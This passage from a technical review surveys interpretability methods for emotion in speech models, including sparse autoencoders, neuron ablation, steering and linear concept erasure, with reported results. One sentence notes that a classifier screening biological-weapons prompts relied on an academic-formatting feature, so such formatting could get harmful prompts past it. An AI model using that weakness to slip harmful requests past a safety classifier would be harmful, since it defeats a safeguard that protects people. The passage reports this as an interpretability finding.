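| Without CKA | 80.7% | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| With plain CKA | 81.2% | 91.7% | 87.6% |
| With weighted CKA | 83.9% | 92.6% | 91.4% |

Results improve on all three corpora, but the largest gain, on SAVEE, rests on few recordings. The overall SAVEE accuracies of 85.83%, 89.17% and 92.50% match 103, 107 and 111 correct answers out of 120, the number of recordings by each SAVEE speaker. If the test set had 120 recordings, each improvement is only four more correct answers.

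## Finding emotion features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels, unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a label the researcher chose in advance. After training the SAE, the researcher checks whether any of its features are active mainly in angry or sad speech.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as raised voices, one particular vowel and a humming fridge. A common explanation is that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions.

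### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z with one strength for each feature:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

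x̂ = b_pre + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is the direction of feature j in activation space, usually scaled to length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

Another way to make z sparse is to replace TopK with an L1 penalty and minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣⱼzⱼ. This penalty also shrinks the feature strengths. Suppose x − b_pre is exactly a times one feature's direction. If that feature is given strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 3 becomes 2.8, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 is switched off, so faint traces of emotion could disappear.

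TopK avoids this shrinkage but assigns k features to every vector, whether it comes from a shout or silence. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated sounds can use more features than simple ones. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) found that BatchTopK worked slightly better than two alternatives for speech encoders.

Some features, called dead features, never activate after training. *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani, 2025) used only TopK models because plain ReLU produced so many dead features. Another remedy is to add a training term that makes inactive features reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

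Researchers must choose an SAE's dictionary size, the number of features it learns, without a formula for the right value. Pluth and colleagues applied SAEs to the 192-entry vectors of a speaker recognition model. With 200 features, one feature identified Spanish speech with 99.2% precision and 95.5% recall. With 300, that feature split into one for Spanish-speaking men and one for Spanish-speaking women. An anger feature could split in the same way, so the number of anger features found in a layer partly depends on the dictionary size.

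The choice of layer matters for sparse autoencoders, as it does for probes. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that using the last layer lowered the score by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of audio encoder and task it covers.

### From frames to whole recordings

Researchers usually train an SAE on shuffled vectors, each representing a single frame or token. For each layer, Aparin and colleagues used 200,000 batches of 2,500 vectors, a total of 500 million vectors or just under 2,800 hours of audio.

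The alternative is to average over time first and train the autoencoder on one vector per recording. Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, did this with a weighted average for a Whisper-based detector of Parkinson's disease, because they had recordings of only 260 people. Their dictionary had 64 entries. Averaging first makes it practical to use small datasets, but a brief sob may contribute too little to the average for its feature to be among the top k.

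An SAE trained on frames gives about 150 vectors of feature strengths for the three-second Friday sentence, one for each frame, and the researcher has to summarise them. Suppose one feature has strength 3 in 10 of the 150 vectors, and another has strength 0.2 in all of them.

| Summary | Brief, strong feature | Steady, weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 0.2 |
| Active at least once | yes | yes |
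| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean × share of vectors where active | 0.013 | 0.2 |

The maximum favours events such as a sob or a laugh, while the last summary favours qualities that persist through a sentence. The mean does not distinguish between the two features.

Counting a feature as present if it is active at least once makes the result depend on the length of the recording. If a feature is active at random in 1% of vectors, the chance that it appears at least once in a three-second recording of 150 vectors is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If a sad speaker takes four seconds to say the same sentence, the recording has 200 vectors and the chance rises to 87%. The feature would seem to be associated with sadness, with a difference of nine percentage points, even though it is unrelated to emotion. Comparing sections of equal length avoids this problem.

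### Picking out the emotion features

The simplest way to find emotion features is to compare matched recordings. If the same speaker says the same sentence in a neutral and an angry voice, the researcher can calculate a selectivity score for each feature:

Δ = share of angry recordings where it is active − share of neutral recordings where it is active

The score runs from −1 to 1. It considers one feature at a time, so it misses features that are informative only in combination.

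A sparse probe tests combinations of features. The researcher first ranks the features, for example by how much a feature's average strength differs between emotions relative to its variation within each emotion. The researcher then trains a classifier on only the top 1, 10 or 100 features. Plotting accuracy against the number of features shows how concentrated the emotion information is. Removing the top features and retraining shows how much of it the remaining features carry.

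Checking what a feature represents by listening to the recordings that activate it most is harder than the equivalent check for text. Pluth and colleagues found that most features matched nothing obvious in the audio, so they used labelled recordings instead. Plantinga and colleagues correlated features with measured properties of the sound, and *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses linear probes to link them to acoustic properties. These methods can show that a supposed anger feature mostly follows pitch or loudness.

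Researchers can also automate the description of features. A captioning model describes the clips that activate a feature most, and a language model summarises what the captions have in common. The summary can be wrong or too general if the captions miss what the feature responds to. In Aparin and colleagues' work, a feature that responded to the sound "ba" got the description "a man is speaking" because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and other sounds. Captions can also reflect the words spoken, so a feature that responds to something else might get the description "angry" because its clips contain angry sentences.

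### How many features pass by chance

Testing every feature in a large dictionary can produce many false positives. If none of 16,384 features is related to anger and a researcher tests each one at the 1% level, about 164 will pass by chance. Repeating the search over 12 layers and six emotions would produce about 11,800 false positives.

The best scores can also be high by chance. Suppose that each feature is active in a random half of all recordings, and the researcher has 20 pairs of angry and neutral readings. One or two of the 16,384 features will then have a selectivity of 0.6 or more, but their expected selectivity on 20 new pairs is zero.

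For this reason, researchers should select features on one set of recordings and test them on another, with different speakers and sentences. Of the 164 chance findings, only one or two would pass a second test at the 1% level. Researchers should report the score from the second set, because selection inflates the score from the first.

Another option is to use a stricter threshold of 1% divided by 16,384, or about 0.0000006, which makes it unlikely that even one feature passes by chance. But a simple test that counts how often a feature is stronger in the angry recording would then need at least 21 independent pairs, even if the feature were stronger in every one.

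Neither approach removes confounds. If the angry recordings in both sets contain more of a certain vowel, a feature for that vowel will pass both tests.

### Six features per emotion in a text-to-speech model

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* is the most complete study of emotion features so far, and it avoids many of these confounds by generating its own speech. It examines IndexTTS2, a model that takes one reference clip for the speaker's voice and another for the emotional style. The SAE's training data came from 56,000 generations, one for each combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. For each speech token, the SAE converts a 1,280-entry activation from layer 16 of the language-model stage into 4,096 features, 32 of which are active.

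The researchers then computed selectivity scores from a separate set of 43,408 generations, evenly split between anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. The sentences had neutral content, such as "The package was delivered this morning." Most scores were close to zero, and a few were very high. The six best features for anger all scored 1, meaning each was active in every angry generation and in none of the matched neutral ones.

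With more than 10,000 generations per condition, a score of 1 can't be due to chance, but it could still be due to a confound because the style clips came from the acted dialogues in IEMOCAP. If the angry clips also shared a microphone or a few speakers, a feature might have tracked the microphone or the voices rather than anger. The three emotions had no top-six features in common.

To see what a single feature does, the researchers increased its strength while the model generated neutral sentences. Average pitch rose from 168 to 191 Hz, a little over two semitones, and amplitude rose by about 16%, but duration did not change significantly. In a test on 20 sentences, increasing a feature's strength generally made the voice brighter and decreasing it made the voice duller. We would also expect a feature for arousal to raise pitch and loudness, so these measurements don't show that the feature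 is specific to one emotion.

For full emotion control, the researchers added the same amount α to all six features at every token, which approximately adds α times the sum of their six directions to the activation. They compared this method with using a dense emotion direction and with using six randomly chosen features. An automatic score measured how similar the result was to an average of real emotional recordings, and 20 listeners rated the speech from 0 to 5.

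| | Selected features | Dense direction | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to anger | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.892 |
| Similarity to happiness | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Similarity to sadness | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| Listeners: target emotion | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Listeners: naturalness | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 |

The listeners' judgments are better evidence than the similarity scores. Listeners heard a clear difference between selected and random features, but the similarity scores for anger and sadness were barely different. Small differences in these scores are also hard to trust because the recordings used to compute them came from IEMOCAP, the source of the style clips, and because two other ways of selecting features, by magnitude and by individual tokens, scored worse than random selection for anger (0.822 and 0.825).

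The selected features had only a slight advantage over the dense direction, and the ratings have no measure of spread. The advantage was clearer under strong steering, where a transcription model got 0.57% of the words wrong with the selected features and 2.86% with the dense direction.

Conversely, lowering the features in emotional speech moved it towards neutral, with similarity scores between 0.924 and 0.941. For sadness, however, random features scored almost as high (0.939 compared with 0.941).

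The researchers also trained an SAE with 10,240 features. It reconstructed the activations more accurately but spread emotion over more features, so they used the smaller SAE. This was sensible for building a control, but the figure of six features per emotion depends on the chosen dictionary and cut-off and is not a count of units in IndexTTS2.

### Laughter, whispering and vowels in Whisper and HuBERT

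Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT Base and Whisper Small. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, with 50 active per vector on average. The training audio was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds, and included the emotional corpora ESD, CREMA-D, Expresso and MELD.

They first tested whether two SAEs trained from different random initial weights learn the same features. They counted a feature in the first SAE as stable if the second had a feature that was active at the same time in more than half of the frames where either was active. They ran this comparison only on HuBERT.

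| Audio used for the comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Sound effects | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

For speech, layers 10 and 12 are the only ones where over 50% of features are stable, although the paper's summary gives that figure without limiting it to those layers. Emotion probes on HuBERT Base do best between layers 1 and 7, where most features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained. A researcher who finds an anger feature in layer 4 should therefore train several SAEs and check whether the feature reappears.

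Some features matched particular vocal events, which are relevant to emotion, though an event such as a laugh is much easier to define than an emotion such as happiness. In layer 4 of HuBERT, one feature detected whispering with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.6. Aparin and colleagues tried many thresholds for each feature, and their procedure includes no second set of recordings to check the results, so 0.6 may be too high. Both models had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, but no single feature reliably detected breathing.

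The emotion classifiers were trained on the five emotions in the English part of ESD. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions didn't reduce accuracy and may have increased it. Tasks with two classes, such as telling clean speech from noisy speech, needed about 10 to 150 features, while the tasks with five classes, emotion and accent, needed between 500 and 3,000. Removing the information took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

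The paper's most quoted result is that erasing a concept requires removing only 19–27% of features, but this comes from a test on spoken letters, not emotion. Removing the 1,152 features most informative about the letter "A" (19%) made it almost unrecognisable to a classifier. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of features were removed. Yet one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, so a feature can be an excellent detector even when hundreds of others carry the same information.

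The number of features to remove also depended on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, erasing a vowel required removing only 160 to 400 features. Aparin and colleagues consider this estimate too low, because the penalty may stop the classifier from finding information that is still there. But they had fewer recordings than features, and the recordings came from only five speakers, so the classifier was unstable without the penalty.

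They also used the features to make Whisper less likely to detect speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features reduced these false detections from 37% to 11% on average, while the error rate in transcribing real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the adjustment raised that error rate to 98.4%. In a separate comparison, replacing Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without adjusting any features, reduced false detections on one noise dataset from 51% to 36%, so part of the improvement may come from reconstruction error.

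A final experiment compared features with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 19 people who listened to an audiobook for 15 minutes. For 1,000 features from each model, Aparin and colleagues used 6 minutes of data to choose the time lag at which the feature was most strongly related to the EEG. They then tested that lag on the other 9 minutes, correcting for the number of tests. About 1% of Whisper features and 1.5% of HuBERT features passed. Without the correction, two tests per feature at the 5% level would have produced about 100 chance results for each model. Many of the features that passed responded to particular vowels, so the experiment links a few speech features to brain activity but provides no evidence about emotion.

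### Naming features in an audio-language model

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) combined feature selection and automatic description for Qwen2-Audio. They trained SAEs on three decoder layers, using about 108,000 clips of general audio and 10,000 from IEMOCAP. Their main dictionary, for layer 26, had eight times as many features as the layer's activations have dimensions, with up to 250 features active per token.

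The researchers scored how well each clip represented a feature by multiplying the feature's mean strength by the share of tokens where it was active, as in the last row of the earlier table. They then used a separate audio model to measure how similar each feature's four most representative clips were, compared with its four least representative, and kept the 5,000 features that scored highest. An audio-language model captioned the clips, and a text model named the concept that the captions shared.

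Experts listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated how well the names fitted. The average was 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 when the same procedure used the model's own neurons. The rating applies only to features already selected for having similar clips, so it doesn't measure how many features in the whole dictionary are interpretable.

Faisal and colleagues also set features linked to an emotion to a high value and asked a language model to judge whether Qwen2-Audio's answer had changed to that emotion. The answer changed for 75% of neutral IEMOCAP recordings steered towards happy, 68% of sad ones steered towards happy and 47% of happy ones steered towards angry. Steering neurons instead succeeded in at most 13% of these cases. But neurons are a weak baseline, and without a comparison with random SAE features or a dense emotion direction, we can't tell how much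 selecting the features contributed.

### How much of a label survives

An SAE can describe activations neatly but lose the information of interest. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for accent in four audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound into codes and then reconstruct it. They averaged each recording's representation over time, then trained one classifier on that average and another on the SAE's sparse version of it. Neither the SAE nor the classifiers were trained on the test speakers.

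Classification of American and British accents became less accurate for every codec when the number of active features was limited to 5% of the original vector's length. The F1 score fell by 16 to 20 points for one version of EnCodec and by 3 to 10 points for the other three codecs. The loss was close to zero when the limit was 25% or more. An emotion study could report the same comparison to show whether its SAE kept the emotion information.

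Wang and colleagues then gave one classifier only the identities of the active features in the sparse code, and another only the features' strengths, sorted from largest to smallest without feature labels. For the codec DAC, using only the sorted strengths lost 3 to 5 points, while using only the identities lost 10 to 12. Because a classifier could recognise the accent without knowing which features were active, successful accent recognition does not show that DAC's dictionary contains an "accent feature". In the two codecs trained to imitate HuBERT and WavLM, the accent information was mainly in which features were active.

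A small loss seems to show that the sparse code retains the information. Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of interpretability, but a classifier that combines hundreds of features isn't necessarily easier to understand than an ordinary probe.

### Comparisons with probes and random baselines

An SAE is probably the wrong tool for detecting a known emotion. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations on text models. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, including whether a tweet sounds happy. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. In the other, Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE, and that prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better.

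Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activations. But a reconstruction, like a later layer, can make the information easier to read, which could explain the gain in emotion accuracy that Aparin and colleagues may have seen.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones or slightly better: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. Therefore, if the clips that activate a feature sound alike, or an intervention on it succeeds, that is only weak evidence that training discovered the model's own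 features.

Peng and colleagues reply that these evaluations test the wrong use of SAEs, in which the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect or change it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, and cite work that used them to find out what makes people click on news headlines. They also note that results for known concepts have been improving.

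The Parkinson's study is an example of this use in speech. Plantinga and colleagues correlated the features of their detector with many acoustic measurements, rather than testing one property chosen in advance. The strongest correlation was with how much the spectrum changes from moment to moment, which tends to be lower in patients. Replacing the detector's internal vector with the SAE's reconstruction lowered its F1 score by less than two points, so the features described most of what the detector relied on. However, a search over many features and measurements needs the same precautions against chance results as a search for emotion features.

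In emotion research, this makes SAEs a useful way to check a probe. If a linear probe scores anger as w·x + b, the score for the reconstruction is

w·x̂ + b = w·b_pre + b + Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ)

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. If the largest contribution comes from a feature that is active during background hum, the researcher has found an unlabelled confound. Aparin and colleagues describe a similar case in a text model, where a classifier for prompts about biological weapons relied on a feature for academic formatting. This formatting made the classifier more likely to label a prompt harmless, so people could use it to get harmful prompts past the classifier.

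### Are the features the model's own units?

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues found only a weak link between how accurately features predict a model's activations and how specific those features are to one class. They were testing whether accurate reconstruction, often taken as evidence that an SAE has found the units in which a model works, is a reliable sign of this. They studied seven audio encoders with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the next layer's activations instead of reconstructing the current ones. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but in a Whisper model that they call Whisper-S, they found no routes between layers that were specific to a single class. Across all layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and class specificity was only 0.123.

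They also found that the features that mattered for classification in Whisper-S stopped firing when they degraded the audio, although the overall direction of the activations stayed stable. A feature that detects sadness in clean studio recordings might therefore not fire on a telephone call, even if the model's representation has barely changed.

The result doesn't show that Whisper lacks interpretable units. An SAE looks for directions that add together and are rarely active at the same time, and a model may organise emotion differently. Sadov found that even without an SAE, many individual neurons in Whisper Tiny, the smallest version, correspond to recognisable sounds, although they also respond to unrelated ones. A fair test of an SAE should therefore compare its features with individual neurons as well as random features.

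An SAE may also fail to capture all the emotion information in the activations. The SAE for IndexTTS2 left about 13% of the normalised activations unexplained, and some of that remainder could encode emotion. Like CKA, SAE training gives most weight to directions with large variance, so an SAE can miss a low-variance direction that separates two emotions. If a probe trained on the reconstruction error x − x̂ predicts emotion well, the dictionary is missing some of the emotion information.

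### One feature or a pattern over many

The studies seem to differ on how widely emotion is spread across features. In IndexTTS2, six features were enough to give neutral speech a recognisable emotion, and for happiness even one had a consistent effect. In HuBERT and Whisper, classifiers needed hundreds of features or more to separate five emotions. Batra and colleagues found a similar contrast between encoders. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model trained on sounds and captions, evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features, while in speech encoders it was spread over broader and less specific sets.

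The steering results show that a few features can produce an effect, while the classifier's accuracy measures how many are needed to recover most of the information. As with the vowels, the few features that produce an effect may not contain all of the information.

Pluth and colleagues could identify language and hold music in their SAEs, which are properties that are either present or absent. They saw no clear sign of how the SAEs encoded properties that vary continuously, such as emotion, pitch and speaking rate. They also found no feature for English, the most common language in their data, and suggest that the SAE treated it as the default. Neutral speech might lack a feature for the same reason.

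A feature's strength can't be negative, so a single arousal scale centred on average speech needs two features, one for calmer speech and one for more excited speech. A plane of valence and arousal needs at least three, and an SAE may use many more, each covering a small region. Eight emotion features could therefore represent eight separate emotions or eight parts of the same plane. Plotting each feature's strength against listeners' ratings of valence and arousal would help distinguish these cases.

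## Testing whether the model uses what was found

Probes, similarity scores and sparse autoencoders can't show whether the model uses the information they find. To test this, researchers change activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets chosen neurons or features to zero | The model needs them for its normal performance |
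| Erasure | Removes every direction from which a linear probe can read emotion | The model needs that information, or something correlated with it |
| Activation patching | Replaces activations with those from a matched recording in another emotion | The replaced activations carry the difference that the output depends on |
| Steering | Adds to or amplifies chosen activations | The change is enough to move the output |

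Almost any large change makes a network perform worse, so these results need controls. Switching off the same number of random neurons, or shifting activations by the same amount in a random direction, shows how much damage a change of that size does. Tests on other emotions show whether the effect is specific to one emotion. Researchers should also measure transcription accuracy, because if steering towards anger makes the model get half the words wrong, it has changed much more than the emotion. They should try several strengths too, since an effect that appears only when the output is badly degraded is weak evidence.

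### Ranking neurons by emotion

Every decoder layer in these models has a feed-forward step that multiplies each neuron's gate g by another value v. The layer adds the product to its output along that neuron's own direction. Setting g to 0 removes the neuron's contribution, and multiplying g by 1 + α amplifies it.

Zhao and colleagues used these gates to look for emotion-sensitive neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They gave the models recordings from IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast and prompted them to choose one of five numbered emotions. They shuffled the numbering for every recording so that a tendency to pick a particular number, such as 3, couldn't favour one emotion.

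The researchers computed a firing rate for each neuron and emotion, which is the share of token positions where the neuron's gate was positive. They then compared four ways of ranking neurons by these rates. In this invented example, each method ranks a different neuron first for anger.

| Neuron | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral | Method that ranks it first for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
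| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Firing rate (LAP) |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Entropy (LAPE) |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Margin over the runner-up (ConAct) |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Deviation from the mean (MAD) |

Ranking by firing rate selects neuron A, which is active whatever the emotion and probably helps process every recording. Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread over the emotions, and a low value means one emotion dominates. Neuron B has the lowest entropy, 1.66 bits compared with 2 for neuron A, but it fires so rarely that switching it off may change little.

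The margin is the highest firing rate minus the second highest, which is 0.30 for neuron C. The last method, deviation, takes the absolute difference between the rate for anger and the average rate, which is 0.30 for neuron D and 0.225 for neuron C. Neuron D is informative because it tends to be silent during angry speech. Switching it off puts it in its usual state for anger, so the expected effect of the ablation is less clear. The margin and deviation methods gave similar results.

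Zhao and colleagues selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, about 2,650 neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. Smaller sets already had emotion-specific effects. Larger sets had stronger effects but did more damage to other emotions. They tested the neurons on recordings they had not used for selection, with 200 per emotion from IEMOCAP and MELD and 500 from MSP-Podcast.

### The self-cross gap

The self-effect is the change in accuracy on the emotion whose neurons the researcher switched off. The cross-effect is the average change on the other four. Subtracting one from the other gives the self-cross gap:

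self-cross gap = self-effect − cross-effect

With the margin method, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell by 13.50 points on the matching emotion and rose by 1.75 points on the others, a gap of −15.25 points. The table gives averages over the three corpora.

| Model | Ranking method | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Margin | −13.50 | +1.75 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-Audio | Margin | −11.65 | +0.44 | −12.09 |
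| Audio Flamingo 3 | Margin | −14.63 | +0.70 | −15.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Firing rate | −7.62 | −7.33 | −0.29 |
| Kimi-Audio | Firing rate | +0.27 | −0.55 | +0.83 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Firing rate | −34.62 | −35.30 | +0.68 |

The last row shows why the self-effect alone is not enough. Switching off neurons ranked by firing rate lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score by about 35 points on every emotion, more than twice the drop from the margin method. But the gap is close to zero, so the damage is general. The model normally averaged about 54% over the three corpora, and losing 35 points leaves it at about 19%, roughly chance level for five options.

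Random neurons changed accuracy by at most about half a point. They are a fairly weak control, because neurons that differ between emotions may also matter more to the model in general. Neurons selected for another emotion are a stricter control because the same method selected them. The cross-effect provides this comparison and makes the result convincing. Zhao and colleagues report no transcription test, so the neurons may also matter for other speech tasks.

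The size of the gap depends on the recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni it was −23.00 points on MELD but only −7.83 on MSP-Podcast, the corpus with the most varied speakers. Neurons selected on one corpus still had emotion-specific effects on the others, although these effects were less reliable for neutral speech.

### Losing an emotion or avoiding an answer

A large gap doesn't prove that the model has lost its ability to recognise anger. The ablation might only make the model less likely to answer "angry". Its accuracy on angry recordings would then fall, and its accuracy on the others would rise slightly because it would mislabel fewer of them as angry.

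The results for Qwen2.5-Omni partly fit this pattern. On a test set with equal numbers of all five emotions, the average change in overall accuracy is (−13.50 + 4 × 1.75) / 5 = −1.3 points. Gains on the other four emotions offset about half of the loss on one. Comparing how often the model wrongly answers "angry" before and after the ablation would help distinguish a change in recognition from a change in response bias.

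Steering Qwen2.5-Omni by amplifying the same neurons raised its accuracy on the matching emotion by 2.73 points and lowered it on the others by 0.60 on average. Averaged over the five emotions, the change is (2.73 − 4 × 0.60) / 5, or less than 0.1 points. The gains in the other two models were similarly small (1.94 and 3.35 points), and losses on the other emotions largely cancelled them too. Steering moved the answers towards the chosen emotion but hardly made the models better at recognising emotion.

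These gains also require someone to know the correct emotion in advance. Zhao and colleagues tried methods that don't, such as amplifying the neurons for whichever emotion the model chose on a first attempt. The best averages were about one point higher than without intervention, and Kimi-Audio often got worse. On IEMOCAP, for example, its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.6% when they strongly amplified the neurons for its first answer.

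They selected neurons using firing rates from only the recordings that the model had classified correctly, to keep errors from blurring the statistics. In these recordings, the labeled emotion always matches the model's answer, so this method can't distinguish a neuron that responds to an angry voice from one that helps to choose the answer "angry". Misclassified recordings could separate the two, because the label and the answer differ.

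The words could also explain the results, since all three corpora contain speech whose words can reveal the emotion. A neuron that responds to "dreadful" could pass every test so far. Repeating the experiment on a corpus with a crossed design, such as CREMA-D, where actors speak the same sentences with different emotions, could rule this out.

### Other languages and faces

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that the sets of emotion neurons for two languages usually had a Jaccard similarity below 0.10. Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, and a value of 0.10 means each set shares about 18% of its neurons with the other. This overlap is small, but two random sets, each containing 0.5% of the neurons, would share only about 0.5% of their members.

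Selecting neurons from eight languages together worked better than using one language, though the benefit varied by model. Averaged over 12 languages, the gap in Kimi-Audio was −17.60 points with pooled selection and −13.66 with the best single language. In Audio Flamingo 3, the gaps were −9.92 and −5.83. In MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, pooling widened the gap by less than half a point. More recordings can't fully explain the advantage, because adding recordings in one language stopped helping after about 50 per emotion.

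The selection also penalised neurons whose scores varied between languages, but the best penalty was close to zero, so most of the benefit came from pooling itself. Each language had only one corpus, so the low overlap may reflect differences in microphones, speakers and acting as much as differences in language. Activation patterns were associated with whether the speech was acted or natural at least as strongly as with how closely related the languages were.

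Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, tested whether the neurons respond only to speech. They selected one set of neurons while three models classified speech and another while the same models classified photographs of faces. They then switched off each set during both tasks. The table shows the self-cross gaps.

| Model | Speech task, speech neurons | Speech task, face neurons | Face task, face neurons | Face task, speech neurons |
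|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −16.30 | −9.37 | −28.33 | −18.93 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −7.00 | −4.87 | −11.16 | −5.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.47 | −8.43 | −10.65 | −6.47 |

Neurons from the other task produced 45% to 70% of the effect of neurons from the same task. Photographs contain no pitch, loudness or spoken words, so some of the speech neurons must do more than respond to these cues. They may represent emotion in a form that faces and voices share.

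These neurons may also help the model choose an answer, since both tasks used the same five emotions. The models answered with a letter, but the researchers shuffled the options, so the neurons can't simply promote a particular letter. A model could still select "anger" before matching it to a letter. Zhao and colleagues accept that neurons in late layers may combine evidence from the input with this kind of choice.

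### Beyond the decoder's feed-forward neurons

All these experiments changed only feed-forward neurons in the decoder. They therefore provide little evidence about the speech encoder, the projector or the attention steps, any of which could contain equally important information.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined Whisper's encoder in *Behind the Scenes*, but without this kind of intervention. They adapted it to emotion recognition with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. On IEMOCAP, the large-v2 encoder reached a balanced accuracy of 77.4% with LoRA, compared with 58.2% when they trained only a classifier on top.

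They applied the final classifier to every layer's activations to see where the improvement arose. In the adapted encoder, the classifier's predictions agreed much more with the final answer from around layer 27 of 32. The early layers had changed little. This suggests that adaptation to emotion happens mainly in the last layers, although a classifier trained on the final layer may also fail on earlier ones because they encode the same information differently.

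Ma and colleagues also found that the late layers' updates pointed increasingly against the activations they were added to. They interpret this as the encoder suppressing information irrelevant to emotion. This is plausible, but they didn't change any activations to test it. Switching off the LoRA matrices one layer at a time would show which ones the model needs.

### Erasing a linear subspace

Ablation can miss information spread across many neurons. Erasure instead removes directions in activation space. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test on BERT, a text model that predicts words.

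They trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions that the probe relied on. If a direction is w, the new activation is

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the component of x = (3, 1) along w = (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers trained and removed one probe after another until the latest was at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left.

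As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's normal accuracy in these tests was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
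| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm, so BERT apparently didn't use it at that stage. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing either them or random directions left almost nothing of the activations.

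Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to BERT and retrained the last step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the missing labels could account for most of the lost accuracy.

This control would be valuable for emotion because angry speech is usually loud, so erasing anger is likely to erase loudness as well. A researcher could restore the emotion label after erasing it, or erase loudness alone and compare the effects on the model's performance. The erasure must also cover every token position, because attention can copy the emotion from any position where it remains.

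Later methods erase less of the activations. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), for example, finds the smallest change that gives all classes the same average activation. A linear probe can then do no better than one that ignores the activations. For five emotions, LEACE removes at most four directions instead of hundreds. A nonlinear probe or the model's later layers may still be able to recover the emotion, so if erasure has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores emotion. The studies of emotion-sensitive neurons all switch off neurons instead, so they don't show how much speech models depend on the emotion information that linear probes detect.

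### Activation patching between matched recordings

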